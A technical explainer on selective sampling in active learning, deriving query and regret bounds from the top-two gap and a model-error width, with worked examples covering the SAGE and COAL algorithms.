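# How many labels a learner must ask for when it queries only close calls: bounds from the top-two gap and the estimated error

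## The problem: which items should a person label?

Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which the learning program has some control over which examples people label. A label is a person's answer to a question about an item, such as what a photograph shows, whether a web page fits a search, or which of several candidate replies is right. Unlabelled items usually cost almost nothing to collect, while every label takes somebody's time. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of roughly 15 million labelled photographs on which 48,940 annotators in 167 countries worked for more than two years.

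Choosing items carefully can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the items are numbers between 0 and 1, and the right label is "yes" above some unknown cut-off and "no" below it. Finding the cut-off to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels if the numbers are drawn at random, but only about 10 with binary search, which always asks about the midpoint of the range still in doubt. Binary search relies on two conditions that most labelling problems don't meet. The learner must be able to create any item it wants to ask about, and people must always give the same answer to the same question.

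Selective sampling is active learning on a stream. Items arrive one at a time, in an order the learner does not control, and the learner decides whether to ask for a label for each one. *Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers* (Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan, 2012) gives the example of a search engine that must judge whether a page matches a search. Millions of searches arrive every day, too many for any staff to label.

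### The protocol, round by round

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the problem in a general form. In each round t, from 1 to T, an item x_t arrives with K candidate answers. A learned model, the scorer f_t, gives each candidate a score, and the learner picks the candidate with the highest score. The learner then decides whether to make a query, which is a request for one costly label. If it does, a person names an answer y_t and the learner refits the scorer with the new label. If it does not, the scorer stays the same and the learner never finds out whether its pick was right. *Linear Classification and Selective Sampling Under Low Noise Conditions* (Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile) contrasts this with weather forecasting, where the forecaster sees the next day's weather without having to request it.

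Sekhari and colleagues assume nothing about where the items come from, so an adversary may choose them. They do assume that every item x has true scores f*(x), unknown to the learner, which determine the probability that a person names each candidate. In the simplest version, the scores are the probabilities themselves. Otherwise, a fixed function such as the softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

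An item's top-two gap is the probability of its most likely candidate minus that of the second most likely. If people name three candidates with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the gap is 0.2. With only two candidates, a gap of 0.2 means that people split 60 to 40. The gap under the true scores is g*(x), and the gap under the current scorer is ĝ_t(x). The learner can compute ĝ_t(x) but never observes g*(x).

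Regret measures how much the learner loses by not knowing f*. Write k*_t for the candidate with the highest true score in round t and ŷ_t for the learner's pick. Then

regret = Σ_t [ P(y_t = k*_t) − P(y_t = ŷ_t) ].

A round adds nothing to the regret if the learner picks the same candidate as f*. Picking the runner-up adds exactly g*(x_t), and picking a lower candidate adds more. On the item above, picking the second candidate adds 0.2 and picking the third adds 0.3. Half of all people will disagree with even the best pick on that item, but regret does not include this disagreement because no choice could have avoided it.

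The other quantity is N_T, the number of queries in T rounds. A bound on either quantity alone is easy to get but of little use. Suppose there are a million items, each with two candidates and a true gap of 0.2. A learner that flips a coin and never queries has N_T = 0 and an expected regret of 100,000. A learner that queries every item will soon choose well, but it requests a million labels. The hard part is keeping both quantities small in the same run, with regret counted on all rounds, including those without a query.

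The tradeoff between queries and regret also has a limit. Sekhari and colleagues construct a class of √T possible models for which any learner that makes fewer than √T queries has a regret of at least √T on some sequence of items, even though every item in that sequence has a clear gap. Ignoring constants, a learner that asks for fewer than 1,000 labels over a million rounds will make at least 1,000 avoidable mistakes on some sequence.

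### Two reasons for a small gap

When ĝ_t(x) is close to zero, the scorer's top two candidates are nearly tied. One possible reason is that the scorer has been trained on too few labels, and more labels resolve this kind of tie. For example, the linear method in *Robust Selective Sampling from Single and Multiple Teachers* (Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan, 2010) starts with all its weights at zero, so the first item has an estimated gap of zero whatever people think of it.

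The other possible reason is that people themselves split almost evenly, and then more labels only confirm the near-tie. The number of labels needed to tell which of two candidates leads grows as 1/g², where g is the true gap between them. Ignoring constants, that is 25 labels for a gap of 0.2 and 2,500 for a gap of 0.02. Finding the leader also matters less when the gap is smaller, because a wrong pick loses only 0.02 instead of 0.2.

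Bounds on regret and on queries have to account for such items, and they do so through the small-gap count T_ε, the number of rounds on which g*(x_t) is at most a chosen tolerance ε. Dekel and colleagues treat T_ε as a measure of how hard the sequence is. The items and the people determine it, so the learner cannot reduce it.

Whether people agree on a label can depend on who is asked. In their later paper, Dekel and colleagues imagine a search for New York's hockey team that returns the web page of the Kings. A hockey fan knows that New York's team is the Rangers, but other labellers may not. Labellers as a whole can therefore split evenly even when those who know the subject nearly all agree, and a learner that could work out whom to ask would face a wide gap. When equally confident experts contradict each other, no choice of labeller helps, and Dekel and colleagues count those rounds as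 lost.

The learner cannot tell from the estimated gap alone which of the two reasons applies. A gap of 0.02 calls for one decision after three labels on similar items and the opposite decision after 30,000. The learner therefore also needs the width w_t(x), an estimate of how far off its scores on item x may be.

### From disagreement to gaps

The first methods did not use gaps. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, extended their earlier *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling* and studied yes-or-no classifiers with error-free labels. Their standard example is a class of rectangles in the plane, where a point's label is "yes" if it lies inside the target rectangle. After a few labels, many rectangles still fit the data, and together they form the version space. The learner queries only points where two of these rectangles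 disagree, because a label there must eliminate at least one of them, while the label is already known wherever they all agree. Cohn and colleagues call the area of disagreement the region of uncertainty. The probability that a point falls in this region is also an upper bound on the error rate of every remaining rectangle, because the target is one of them and can differ from the others only inside the region.

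One wrong label can break this scheme by permanently removing the true classifier from the version space. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, list several noise-tolerant successors, including A² and RobustCAL, and add their own, which keeps every classifier whose error count is within a calculated slack of the lowest. The learner then queries wherever the remaining classifiers disagree.

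This approach is sound in theory but awkward to run. To skip a query, the learner must establish that infinitely many classifiers agree on the item's label. A known reduction turns this check into a search for the classifier with the fewest errors under one constraint, but Gelbhart and El-Yaniv still consider that search difficult. Dekel and colleagues observe that general schemes of this type are computationally hard even for linear classifiers.

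Noise also reduces the savings. Cavallanti and colleagues cite a lower bound by Kääriäinen: if the best linear classifier errs on a fraction η of items, a learner that must cope with any distribution needs on the order of (η/e)² labels to bring its error rate within e of η. With η at 10%, coming within one percentage point takes about 100 labels, and coming within a tenth of a point takes about 10,000. In the noise-free binary search, the same tenfold gain in accuracy takes three or four extra labels.

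A separate line of work gave up generality for speed. It assumes two candidate labels and a linear model, in which a person gives item x the label +1 with probability (1 + u·x)/2 for some fixed unknown vector u. The true gap is then the absolute value of u·x, and the learner estimates u by a form of least squares. In 2008 Cavallanti and colleagues analysed a rule under which the learner makes a query when the squared estimated gap is at most 128·ln t/(λN), where N is the number of labels stored so far and λ measures how much the items vary in the direction in which they vary least. The learner asks for the label of the next item, which keeps the stored items a fair random sample. The cut-off falls as labels accumulate, but at any given moment it is the same for every item. Someone also has to supply λ, and the analysis requires items that arrive at random from a fixed distribution.

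Two years later, Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan removed those restrictions by computing a separate cut-off for each item. The cut-off is high when earlier queries have not covered the item's direction, and low when the learner has already queried many similar items. The items may come from an adversary that reacts to the learner's choices. The number of queries is at most T_ε plus a term of order d²/ε², where d is the number of features. An earlier method by Strehl and Littman needed on the order of d³/ε⁴. Ignoring logarithms and constants, these expressions equal 2,500 and 625,000 for 10 features and ε = 0.2.

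Later work extended the idea beyond linear models by replacing classifiers with scores. Sekhari and colleagues allow any class of scorers that has a regression oracle, a procedure that fits scores to labels round by round with a guaranteed limit on its total excess loss. Zhu also uses regression to get algorithms that run efficiently. Numerical scores make the computation easier. Checking whether infinitely many classifiers all agree is hard, but the greatest distance between the current score and that of any surviving scorer can be found by maximisation, and for linear scorers a formula bounds it directly. However, this approach requires realizability, the assumption that the true scores f* belong to the class of models the learner can fit. The disagreement-based methods for noisy labels do not need this assumption, because they are measured only against the best classifier in their class,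 however poor it is.

### Why querying the smallest gaps is not enough

Margin sampling is a simpler rule that queries the items with the smallest estimated gaps and leaves out the error estimate. It often works well in practice, but it has no guarantee of the kind described above. Cohn and colleagues had already identified why, using a neural network with outputs between 0 and 1 and a learner that queries wherever the output lies between 0.1 and 0.9. This rule measures the uncertainty of one trained network but misses the disagreement among all the other networks that would fit the same labels. Training also tends to push a network's outputs close to 0 or 1 in regions where it has no labeled examples. In their example, the target consists of two separate regions, and the initial random sample misses one of them. After ten rounds of querying and retraining, the learner had queried around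 the region it had sampled and missed the other.

For example, suppose that a tenth of a million items are of a rare type that shares no features with the rest, and that people prefer candidate B over candidate A on these items by 60 to 40. The learner starts with a random sample that contains three of them. With probability 0.4³, about one in sixteen, all three labels favour A, and least squares estimates the gap at 1, the largest possible value. If the learner queries only when the estimated gap is at most 0.2, it will never query this type again. It will keep choosing A and lose 0.2 on each of about 100,000 items, for a regret of about 20,000, which doubles if the stream is twice as long.

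The same rule also wastes labels on near-ties. If another tenth of the items has a true gap of 0.01, their estimated gaps settle well below 0.2, so the learner keeps asking for the label of every one. It uses about 100,000 labels to avoid at most 1,000 mistakes. Changing the cut-off can't fix both problems. A lower cut-off saves labels on the near-ties but doesn't help with the rare type, and a cut-off high enough to include the rare type would make the learner query every item.

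### A running example

The numerical examples of the later bounds use a stream of T = 1,000,000 items and a linear scorer with d = 10 features. The regression oracle's total excess loss, R, is the most by which its accumulated loss can exceed that of the best fixed linear scorer chosen in hindsight. For linear scorers, Sekhari and colleagues give R as of order d·log T. If the unstated constant is 1, R = 10 × ln 1,000,000, or about 138. R scales in proportion to that constant.

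The tolerance is ε = 0.2, so with two candidates a split of 60 to 40 or closer counts as a near-tie. The algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues never uses ε, which appears only in the analysis. The bounds there hold for every value of ε at once, so the reader may choose the one that gives the smallest total. The small-gap count T_ε has no set value because it depends on the items. It could be zero if every item is clear-cut and a million if every item splits 50 to 50.

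## How the bound on the scorer's error is built

The learner never observes f*, but it does observe its own losses on the queried rounds, and the regression oracle guarantees that their total excess is at most R. From this guarantee, Sekhari and colleagues derive a limit on the total distance between the learner's scores and f*. They then take all models within that limit and define the width as the largest difference between any of them and the scorer on the new item.

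### From excess loss to distance

The function that converts an item's scores into the probabilities of its labels is called the link function, φ. Agarwal (2013), in *Selective sampling algorithms for cost-sensitive multiclass prediction*, analysed selective sampling for labels that follow a generalized linear model, which combines a link with linear scores. Sekhari and colleagues assume that φ is the gradient of a function Φ, and that for any two score vectors u and v

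(λ/2)·‖v − u‖² ≤ Φ(v) − Φ(u) − φ(u)·(v − u) ≤ (L/2)·‖v − u‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The constant λ, the strong convexity of Φ, is the least amount by which Φ curves upward in any direction. If λ is positive, different scores always lead to different probabilities, which is why labels carry information about scores. The constant L, the smoothness, limits the effect in the other direction: a change in the scores changes the probabilities by at most L times as much. The matching loss for scores v and a label y is Φ(v) − v[y], where v[y] is the score of the candidate that the person named.

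With square loss, the scores are themselves probabilities, Φ(v) = ½‖v‖², and λ = L = 1. Up to a constant, the loss is half the squared distance between the scores and a vector with a 1 for the named candidate and 0s elsewhere.

For logistic loss, φ is the softmax, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scorer gave to the named candidate. Here L = ½. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so λ is zero unless the scores are constrained, for example to sum to zero. λ also depends on how close the probabilities can get to 0 or 1, because Φ flattens out there. With two candidates, the curvature of Φ is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first. If the score vectors have length at most 1, as Sekhari and colleagues assume, p stays between about 0.2 and 0.8 and λ is about 0.31. If the probabilities could reach 99%, λ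 would be about 0.02.

The oracle's guarantee holds against every model in the class. By realizability, f* is one of them, so over the queried rounds the scorer's total loss is at most R more than that of f*. With square loss, the difference on a single round s splits into two parts:

loss of f_s − loss of f* = ½‖f_s(x_s) − f*(x_s)‖² + noise.

Suppose people name candidate A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, while the scorer gives A 0.7 and B 0.3. If the person names A, the scorer's loss is 0.09 and that of f* is 0.16, so the scorer's loss is lower by 0.07. If the person names B, the losses are 0.49 and 0.36, so the scorer's is higher by 0.13. The scorer has the lower loss on 60% of labels even though its probabilities are wrong, but its average loss is higher by 0.6 × (−0.07) + 0.4 × 0.13 = 0.01, which is half the squared distance between the two score vectors. The noise is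 the difference between the excess loss on a particular label and this average.

The running total of the noise is a martingale, meaning that each step has mean zero given everything before it. Freedman's inequality limits how far such a total can stray, based on the summed variance of its steps. The variance of each step is at most the squared distance on that round, so a scorer close to f* produces little noise. Let S be the squared distance summed over all queried rounds. With high probability, the noise is then at most S/4 plus a term that grows with ln(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Therefore S/2 ≤ R + S/4 + C·ln(1/δ) for some constant C, which gives S ≤ 4R + 4C·ln(1/δ).

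For other links, strong convexity replaces the equation with an inequality and brings in λ. *No-regret Exploration in Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same step for labels with more than two possible values. Sekhari and colleagues take their constants from a lemma of Agarwal's and get, with probability at least 1 − δ,

S ≤ β, where β = (4/λ)·R + (112/λ²)·ln(4 ln²T/δ).

This argument still holds when the learner chooses which labels to see. The learner decides whether to query before it sees the answer, using only the item and the earlier labels, so the noise on a queried round still has mean zero. The argument would fail if labels were selected after the answers were known. For example, if annotators returned only the answers they felt sure of, the stored labels would no longer follow the probabilities given by f*, and the noise could be biased in the same direction round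 after round.

### The radius in the running example

The radius is β. With square loss, λ = 1, and the running example has R ≈ 138 and T = 1,000,000. For δ = 0.05, the first term is 4R, or about 553. The second term is 112 times the logarithm of 4 ln²T/δ. Since 4 ln²T/δ is about 15,270, its logarithm is about 9.63 and the term is about 1,079. Adding the two terms gives a radius of about 1,630.

Two thirds of that figure comes from the second term, which depends very little on the length of the stream or the confidence required. A stream of a billion items would raise the radius to about 2,000, with most of the increase coming from R. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 would raise it to about 2,070. The link matters much more, because the second term contains 1/λ². With logistic loss (λ = 0.31) and the same R, the radius is about 12,700.

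R depends on the class of scorers and on the best algorithm available for it. For a finite class of |F| models, Sekhari and colleagues give R as of order ln|F|. For linear scorers in which only k of the d features matter, *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) cites an online algorithm whose excess loss is of order k·log t after t rounds. If 2 features out of 1,000 matter, then after a million rounds R is about 28, ignoring constants, compared with about 13,800 for an algorithm whose excess loss scales with d instead of k.

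The method does not require the factor of 112. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) derives a tolerance of R + ln(1/δ), which is 141 for the same R and δ. Its derivation needs only a proof that some algorithm achieves R, so the learner never has to run that algorithm. The tolerance of 141 applies to excess logarithmic loss and the radius of 1,630 to squared distance, so the two are in different units. The difference still suggests that much of the radius reflects the proof technique more than uncertainty about f*.

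### The version space and the width

With high probability, then, f* passes a test that the learner can apply to any model. The version space at round t is the set of all models f in the class that pass:

Σ ‖f(x_s) − f_s(x_s)‖² ≤ β, summed over the queried rounds s before t.

The test compares f with the scores that the learner gave at the time, so labels affect the test only through those scores. A single wrong label therefore cannot eliminate f*, although it could in the scheme of Cohn and colleagues. However, the test is slow to eliminate any model. The squared distance between two probability vectors is at most 2, so in the running example no model can fail before the learner has about 816 labels.

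The width is the largest deviation from the current scorer within the version space:

w_t(x) = max ‖f(x) − f_t(x)‖ over all f in the version space.

As long as f* is in the version space, the scorer's error on x is at most w_t(x). This bound applies to every candidate, because a vector's length is at least as large as any of its entries.

Labels on similar items reduce the disagreement within the version space. If the learner has queried n items with identical features, any two surviving models differ in their scores on such an item by at most 2√(β/n). With a radius β of 1,630, the learner needs about 163,000 such labels to bring this bound down to 0.2. An ordinary estimate of a proportion from that many labels has a standard error of about 0.001.

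### What the estimate must satisfy

The version space is one way of getting a width. Another method would serve equally well if it met the same conditions. The first is coverage: with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f_t(x_t)[k] − f*(x_t)[k]| ≤ w_t(x_t) for every round t and every candidate k at once.

The learner must also be able to compute the width from the item and the earlier labels, before it sees the answer. Finally, the width must shrink where labels accumulate, so that only a limited number of queried rounds can have a width above any given level. Without this condition, when scores are probabilities, a width that is always 1 would qualify, and the learner would never have a reason to stop asking for labels.

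Covering all rounds at once barely loosens the bound, because the summed squared distance S never decreases from one round to the next and β is the same throughout. If S is within β at the end of the run, it was within β in every earlier round. The guarantee applies to the whole function f*, so it also covers unseen items, including those an adversary picks after studying the scorer. *Sparsity-Agnostic Linear Bandits with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) describes the same kind of conversion for linear regression, with an adversary choosing both the inputs and the outcomes fed to the online algorithm.

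A separate 95% interval for each item does not meet the first condition. Each interval misses the true score with probability 5%, which means about 50,000 misses in a million rounds. Later labels may never correct a miss that wrongly rules out a tie, because the learner stops asking there. In the earlier example of the rare type, three labels that happened to agree caused a permanent error. Checking repeatedly makes misses more likely. If a learner recomputes an ordinary 95% interval after every label indefinitely, the interval will exclude the true value at some point with probability 1. A learner that stops at the first clear-looking result is especially likely to stop at one of those points.

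A low average error on a test set isn't enough either, because the learner needs to know which items have large errors. A mean squared error of 0.0016 could mean that the scorer is off by 0.04 on every item, which rarely changes the top candidate. It could also mean that the scorer is exactly right on 99% of items and off by 0.4 on the rest, where it might turn a 70 to 30 split into 30 to 70.

The queried items also can't serve as a random test set, because the learner chose the ones it was unsure about. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, account for the resulting shift in distribution by measuring the difficulty of a model class under the worst possible distribution of items instead of the one that generated the stream.

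### The closed form for linear scorers

For linear scorers, the width has a simple formula. Take one candidate, whose score on item x is θ·x for a vector θ of d weights with length at most 1. Write p_s for the score that the learner gave this candidate on queried round s. Every surviving θ has Σ(θ·x_s − p_s)² ≤ β, and since its squared length is at most 1,

Σ (θ·x_s − p_s)² + ‖θ‖² ≤ β + 1.

The left-hand side is a quadratic function of θ. Its minimum is at some point θ̄, and its curvature is given by the data matrix A = I + Σ x_s x_sᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Completing the square gives

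(θ − θ̄)ᵀ A (θ − θ̄) ≤ β + 1,

so the surviving weight vectors all lie in an ellipsoid around θ̄. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the learner has many labels and wide where it has few. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how far the score of any survivor on a new item x can be from θ̄·x:

|θ·x − θ̄·x| ≤ √(β + 1) · √(xᵀA⁻¹x).

The second factor is the norm of x in the inverse data matrix. In the running example, adding 1 to the radius of 1,630 makes no practical difference, so the width is about √β, or 40.4, times this norm.

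*Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) computes the centre θ̄ by regression on the online algorithm's predictions, not on the labels, so θ̄ may differ from the current scorer f_t. A learner that keeps choosing by f_t has to add the distance between f_t(x) and θ̄·x to the width.

As an example, suppose two of the ten features never occur with the other eight, so we can ignore those eight. The learner has 159,999 labels for items with features (1, 0) and 1,599 labels for items with features (0, 1). The data matrix for these two features has 160,000 and 1,600 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

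| New item | Norm in the inverse data matrix | Width |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/√160,000 = 0.0025 | 0.10 |
| (0, 1) | 1/√1,600 = 0.025 | 1.01 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | √(0.36/160,000 + 0.64/1,600) = 0.0201 | 0.81 |

A width of 1.01 is larger than the whole range of a probability score, so 1,599 labels have given the learner no usable information about the second feature. The mixed item's score is nearly as uncertain, although the learner has a good estimate for one of its two features.

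How the labels are spread matters more than how many there are. Suppose instead that all 159,999 labels were for items with features (0.6, 0.8). The width for another such item is 0.10, but for an item with features (1, 0), the norm is √(0.36/160,000 + 0.64), or 0.80, and the width is about 32. The labels determine one weighted sum of the two weights very accurately but leave the individual weights uncertain.

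An ordinary 95% interval for one fixed item uses almost the same formula. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no label is at most 0.5, so the multiplier in that interval is about 1 instead of 40. The multiplier here is larger partly because the bound must cover every item and every round at once, and partly because the constants in β are loose.

### Computing the range for other classes

Few other classes have a formula like this, so for most classes the learner has to search the version space for the most deviant model each time an item arrives. Sekhari and colleagues say their algorithms are not computationally efficient beyond simple classes such as linear functions. If the class isn't convex, even finding its best-fitting model can be NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. A version space without a convenient shape is also hard to search.

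Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues (2017) showed in *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* how to do the search using only regression, provided that the class is convex. In their problem, each candidate has a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner can ask a person for the cost of a particular candidate. The scorer predicts costs, so lower scores are better. The version space for a candidate contains every model whose average squared loss on the labels so far is within a tolerance of the lowest. The plausible range for a new item runs from the lowest to the highest cost that these models predict.

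Their MaxCost routine finds the upper end. Since costs never exceed 1, the model with the highest prediction on x is the one that minimises (g(x) − 1)² while meeting the loss tolerance on this round and on every earlier one. A regression oracle cannot handle such a list of constraints directly, because it can only minimise a weighted sum of squared losses. The routine works around this as follows:

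1. It guesses a value c for the minimum of (g(x) − 1)² and adds "at most c" to the list of constraints.
2. It gives every constraint a weight and merges them all into one weighted sum. Minimising this sum is a regression on the labelled data plus one made-up example, the new item with a cost of 1.
3. If even the minimiser exceeds the merged limit, no model can meet all the constraints, so the guess was too low.
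4. Otherwise the routine raises the weights of the constraints that this model violated relative to those it met easily, and repeats the regression. If many repetitions never show the constraints to be incompatible, the models found along the way approximately meet all of them on average, and the routine lowers c.

A binary search over c then narrows the answer. A matching routine, MinCost, uses a made-up cost of 0. The estimate from MaxCost is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most a chosen amount, so approximation can only widen the range slightly, which does not reduce coverage.

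The routine runs in polynomial time, but the polynomial is very large. For n items with K candidates each, it needs on the order of K(d³ + n⁵/d²) regressions in total, ignoring logarithms, where d now measures the complexity of the class. In the running example with two candidates, that is about 2 × 10²⁸. An earlier version by the same group needed on the order of n² regressions, or 10¹². That version did not enforce the tolerances from earlier rounds, so a model that the learner had already eliminated could return and trigger new queries. Krishnamurthy and colleagues accepted the slower search because it gave a much better bound on the number of labels.

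Zhu and Nowak reduce the computation by updating the version space less often. Their algorithm works in epochs, each ending at twice the round number where the previous one ended, so the version space changes only about 20 times in a million rounds. The algorithm has to compute the ends of the range only to within some accuracy α. Each end takes on the order of ln(1/α) regressions for a convex class and (1/α²)·ln(1/α) for a general one. At α = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 5 regressions for a convex class and 46,000 for a general one.

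For their experiments, Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced the exact search with a shortcut. Adding a made-up example with cost 1 to the data pulls the prediction on x towards 1, and the more weight the example has, the worse the model fits the real labels. The largest weight that keeps the fit within the tolerance therefore gives the highest plausible prediction. They estimate the shift in the prediction from its response to a very small weight, which avoids refitting for every weight. For linear scorers, the time per item is proportional to the number of nonzero features. On about 781,000 Reuters news articles, the resulting learner reached a lower test cost than one that queried everything, with a sixteenth of the queries.

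With the shortcut, however, the guarantee no longer holds. Before the last approximation, the shortcut's ranges lie inside the exact ones, so they tend to be too narrow and can exclude the true score. In their experiments, Krishnamurthy and colleagues also replaced the tolerance from the theory with a tuning parameter. With the published constants, a class of complexity 10 and two candidates, the theoretical tolerance would stay too loose to eliminate any model during the first 170,000 items of the running example.

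Sekhari and colleagues made a similar compromise to use small neural networks. They trained a second network to differ from the scorer on the new item, with a penalty for differing on items already queried. The penalty's weight replaces the radius. They set it to 50 or 200, depending on the number of experts giving labels, after finding that small values such as 1 mostly worked poorly.

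## The query rule: comparing the gap with the possible error

Once the learner has a width for an item, it can check whether its own error could account for the lead of its top candidate. The algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues is called SAGE, short for Selective Sampling with Expert Feedback, and its query rule is a single comparison. On item x in round t, the learner makes a query if

ĝ_t(x) ≤ 2L·w_t(x).

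The estimated gap on the left is a difference between probabilities, while the width is a distance between scores. The smoothness L converts the width into a difference between probabilities. With square loss, L = 1 and the cut-off is twice the width. With logistic loss, L = ½ and the cut-off equals the width.

The cut-off differs from item to item. In the earlier example with two features, items with features (1, 0) have a width of 0.10, so the learner skips the query if its top candidate leads by more than 0.20. Items with features (0, 1) have a width of 1.01 and therefore a cut-off of 2.02. The gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the learner queries every one of these items. It also keeps querying the rare type on which margin sampling failed, even if the first three labels agree, because the width after three labels is about 20.

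### Why an unqueried choice is right

For the proof with two candidates, let h_t(x) be the scorer's probability for candidate B minus its probability for candidate A, and let h*(x) be the same difference under the true scores. The sign of each difference shows which candidate leads, and its size is the gap. If the width is measured on this difference directly, then |h_t(x) − h*(x)| ≤ w_t(x), and the learner queries when |h_t(x)| ≤ w_t(x). If it does not query, |h_t(x)| > w_t(x), so h*(x) is closer to h_t(x) than zero is. Both therefore have the same sign, and the learner picks the same candidate as f*. For example, if h_t(x) is 0.30 and the width is 0.25, h*(x) lies between 0.05 and 0.55, so B also leads under the true scores.

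In their proof sketch, Sekhari and colleagues mistakenly write that the two signs are unequal when the learner does not query, and they repeat the error in the next equation. The rest of the proof relies on the correct version, that the signs are equal.

With K candidates, let a be the learner's pick, and write p_t(k) and p*(k) for the probability of candidate k under the scorer and under the true scores. As long as f* is in the version space, none of the scorer's probabilities is wrong by more than L·w_t(x). For every other candidate k, therefore,

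p*(a) − p*(k) ≥ p_t(a) − p_t(k) − 2L·w_t(x) ≥ ĝ_t(x) − 2L·w_t(x).

The first inequality has a factor of 2 because the scorer may overrate the leader by up to L·w_t(x) and underrate the rival by the same amount. The second inequality holds because no rival is closer to the leader than the runner-up. If the learner does not query, the right-hand side is positive, so a also beats every other candidate under the true scores.

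When the width is defined as the length of a vector, the factor of 2 is larger than it needs to be. The combined error of two entries in a vector of length w is largest when each is w/√2, which gives a total of √2·w, so a cut-off of √2·L·w_t(x) would be just as safe. On items with identical features, where the width shrinks as one over the square root of the number of labels, the smaller factor would halve the number of labels needed before the queries stop. The factor of 2 is needed when the width limits each candidate's score separately, as it does in the closed form for linear scorers.

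The guarantee covers the whole run, so with δ = 0.05 the learner has at least a 95% chance of making no avoidable mistake on any unqueried item, even over a million rounds. δ is not the fraction of unqueried choices that may be wrong.

### Mistakes on queried items

All the regret must then come from queried rounds. The learner picks a candidate before it sees the person's answer, so a wrong pick adds to the regret even if the answer would have corrected it. Using the answer instead of the pick would not remove the regret either, because when people split 60 to 40 on an item, a single answer is the less likely candidate 40% of the time.

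The radius β limits these mistakes. By the argument above, with the scorer and f* exchanged, a wrong pick that loses an amount ℓ requires a distance of at least ℓ/(2L) between the two score vectors. The squared distances on all queried rounds add up to at most β, so large mistakes quickly use up the total. Mistakes that lose more than ε add up to at most 4L²β/ε. Smaller ones can happen only on items with a true gap of at most ε, and there are T_ε of those. Altogether,

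regret ≤ ε·T_ε + 4L²β/ε.

In the running example, the second term is 4 × 1,630/0.2, or about 32,600, while the coin-flipping learner's regret is 100,000. On a stream of a billion items, that learner's regret would grow a thousandfold, to 100 million, but the second term would rise only to about 40,000.

### An example with three candidates

Suppose a scorer rates three replies at 0.62, 0.55 and 0.20, where each score is the probability that a person would find that reply acceptable. A person may accept several replies, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. The top-two gap is 0.07, and L = 1.

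If no score is off by more than 0.03, the cut-off is 0.06 and the learner does not query. In the worst case, the leader's true score is 0.59 and the runner-up's is 0.58, so the order stays the same. If the scores may be off by up to 0.05, the cut-off is 0.10 and the learner queries, because the leader could be as low as 0.57 and the runner-up as high as 0.60. The third reply does not affect either decision, because its true score is at most 0.25.

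Suppose the learner has a separate error bound for each reply: 0.02 for the leader, 0.04 for the runner-up and 0.45 for the third, perhaps because it has seen very few replies like the third. The leader's true score is at least 0.60 and the runner-up's is at most 0.59, so the leader is better than the runner-up. A learner that compared the gap of 0.07 with the top two's combined error of 0.06 would not query, even though the third reply could have a true score of 0.65 and be the best.

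Checking just the top two candidates is therefore safe only if the same bound holds for every candidate. The width in SAGE has this property because it applies to the whole score vector. Here it would be at least 0.45, so the cut-off would be at least 0.90 and the learner would query. With separate bounds, the learner must check that the leader's lowest plausible score is above every rival's highest plausible score.

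That check takes more work but can save queries. If the third reply's error were 0.35 instead of 0.45, its score could be at most 0.55, below the leader's minimum of 0.60. The learner could then skip the query if it used separate bounds, but would still query if it used a common width of 0.35.

### Querying only when the surviving models disagree

The learner can also skip the width and check which candidate each model in the version space ranks first. If they all rank the same candidate first, f* does too, because it is one of them, so the learner can pick that candidate without a query. Otherwise, the learner queries the label. This is the disagreement test of Cohn and colleagues, applied to scorers instead of classifiers.

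For the same version space, this test never requires more queries than the gap rule. The inequality for K candidates holds for any surviving model, so when the gap exceeds the cut-off, every surviving model ranks the learner's pick first. The test can also require fewer queries, because it accounts for errors that move together. Suppose the surviving models all score the first reply 0.07 above the second, but some give 0.57 and 0.50 while others give 0.67 and 0.60. Each score may be off by 0.05, so the gap rule's cut-off is at least 0.10, which is more than the gap, and the learner must query. The test requires no query here, because no surviving model ranks the second reply above the first and a label could not change the choice.

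To get this saving, the learner must instead compute, for each of the K − 1 rivals, the greatest amount by which any surviving model scores that rival above the leader. This is manageable with linear scorers, because the difference between two linear scores is also linear in the weights. For other model classes, the learner has to search over the two candidates' scores jointly.

Sekhari and colleagues use the disagreement test in a setting where the person says only whether the learner's pick was right. Always picking the leader would then reveal little about the other contenders, so on queried rounds their learner starts by picking at random among all the candidates that some surviving model ranks first. It also keeps a running total of how much the surviving models differ in their scores for these contenders. When this total reaches a set limit, the learner starts to favour the leader and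 picks a candidate that trails it by g with probability 1/(K + αg). In the running example with two candidates, both the limit and α are about 70. The learner would then pick a candidate that trails by 0.2 about once in sixteen queries, and one that trails by 0.02 about 29% of the time.

### Asking about one candidate at a time

A label in SAGE names the best candidate and so provides information about all of them. The algorithm of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, which requests the costs of individual candidates instead, is called COAL, for Cost Overlapped Active Learning. On the i-th item, it works as follows:

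1. It computes the lowest and highest plausible cost of each candidate, using the searches described earlier.
2. It finds the candidate with the smallest highest cost and drops every candidate whose lowest cost is above that figure. A dropped candidate cannot be the best.
3. If only one candidate remains, it requests nothing.
4. Otherwise, it requests the cost of each remaining candidate whose plausible range is wider than 1/√i.

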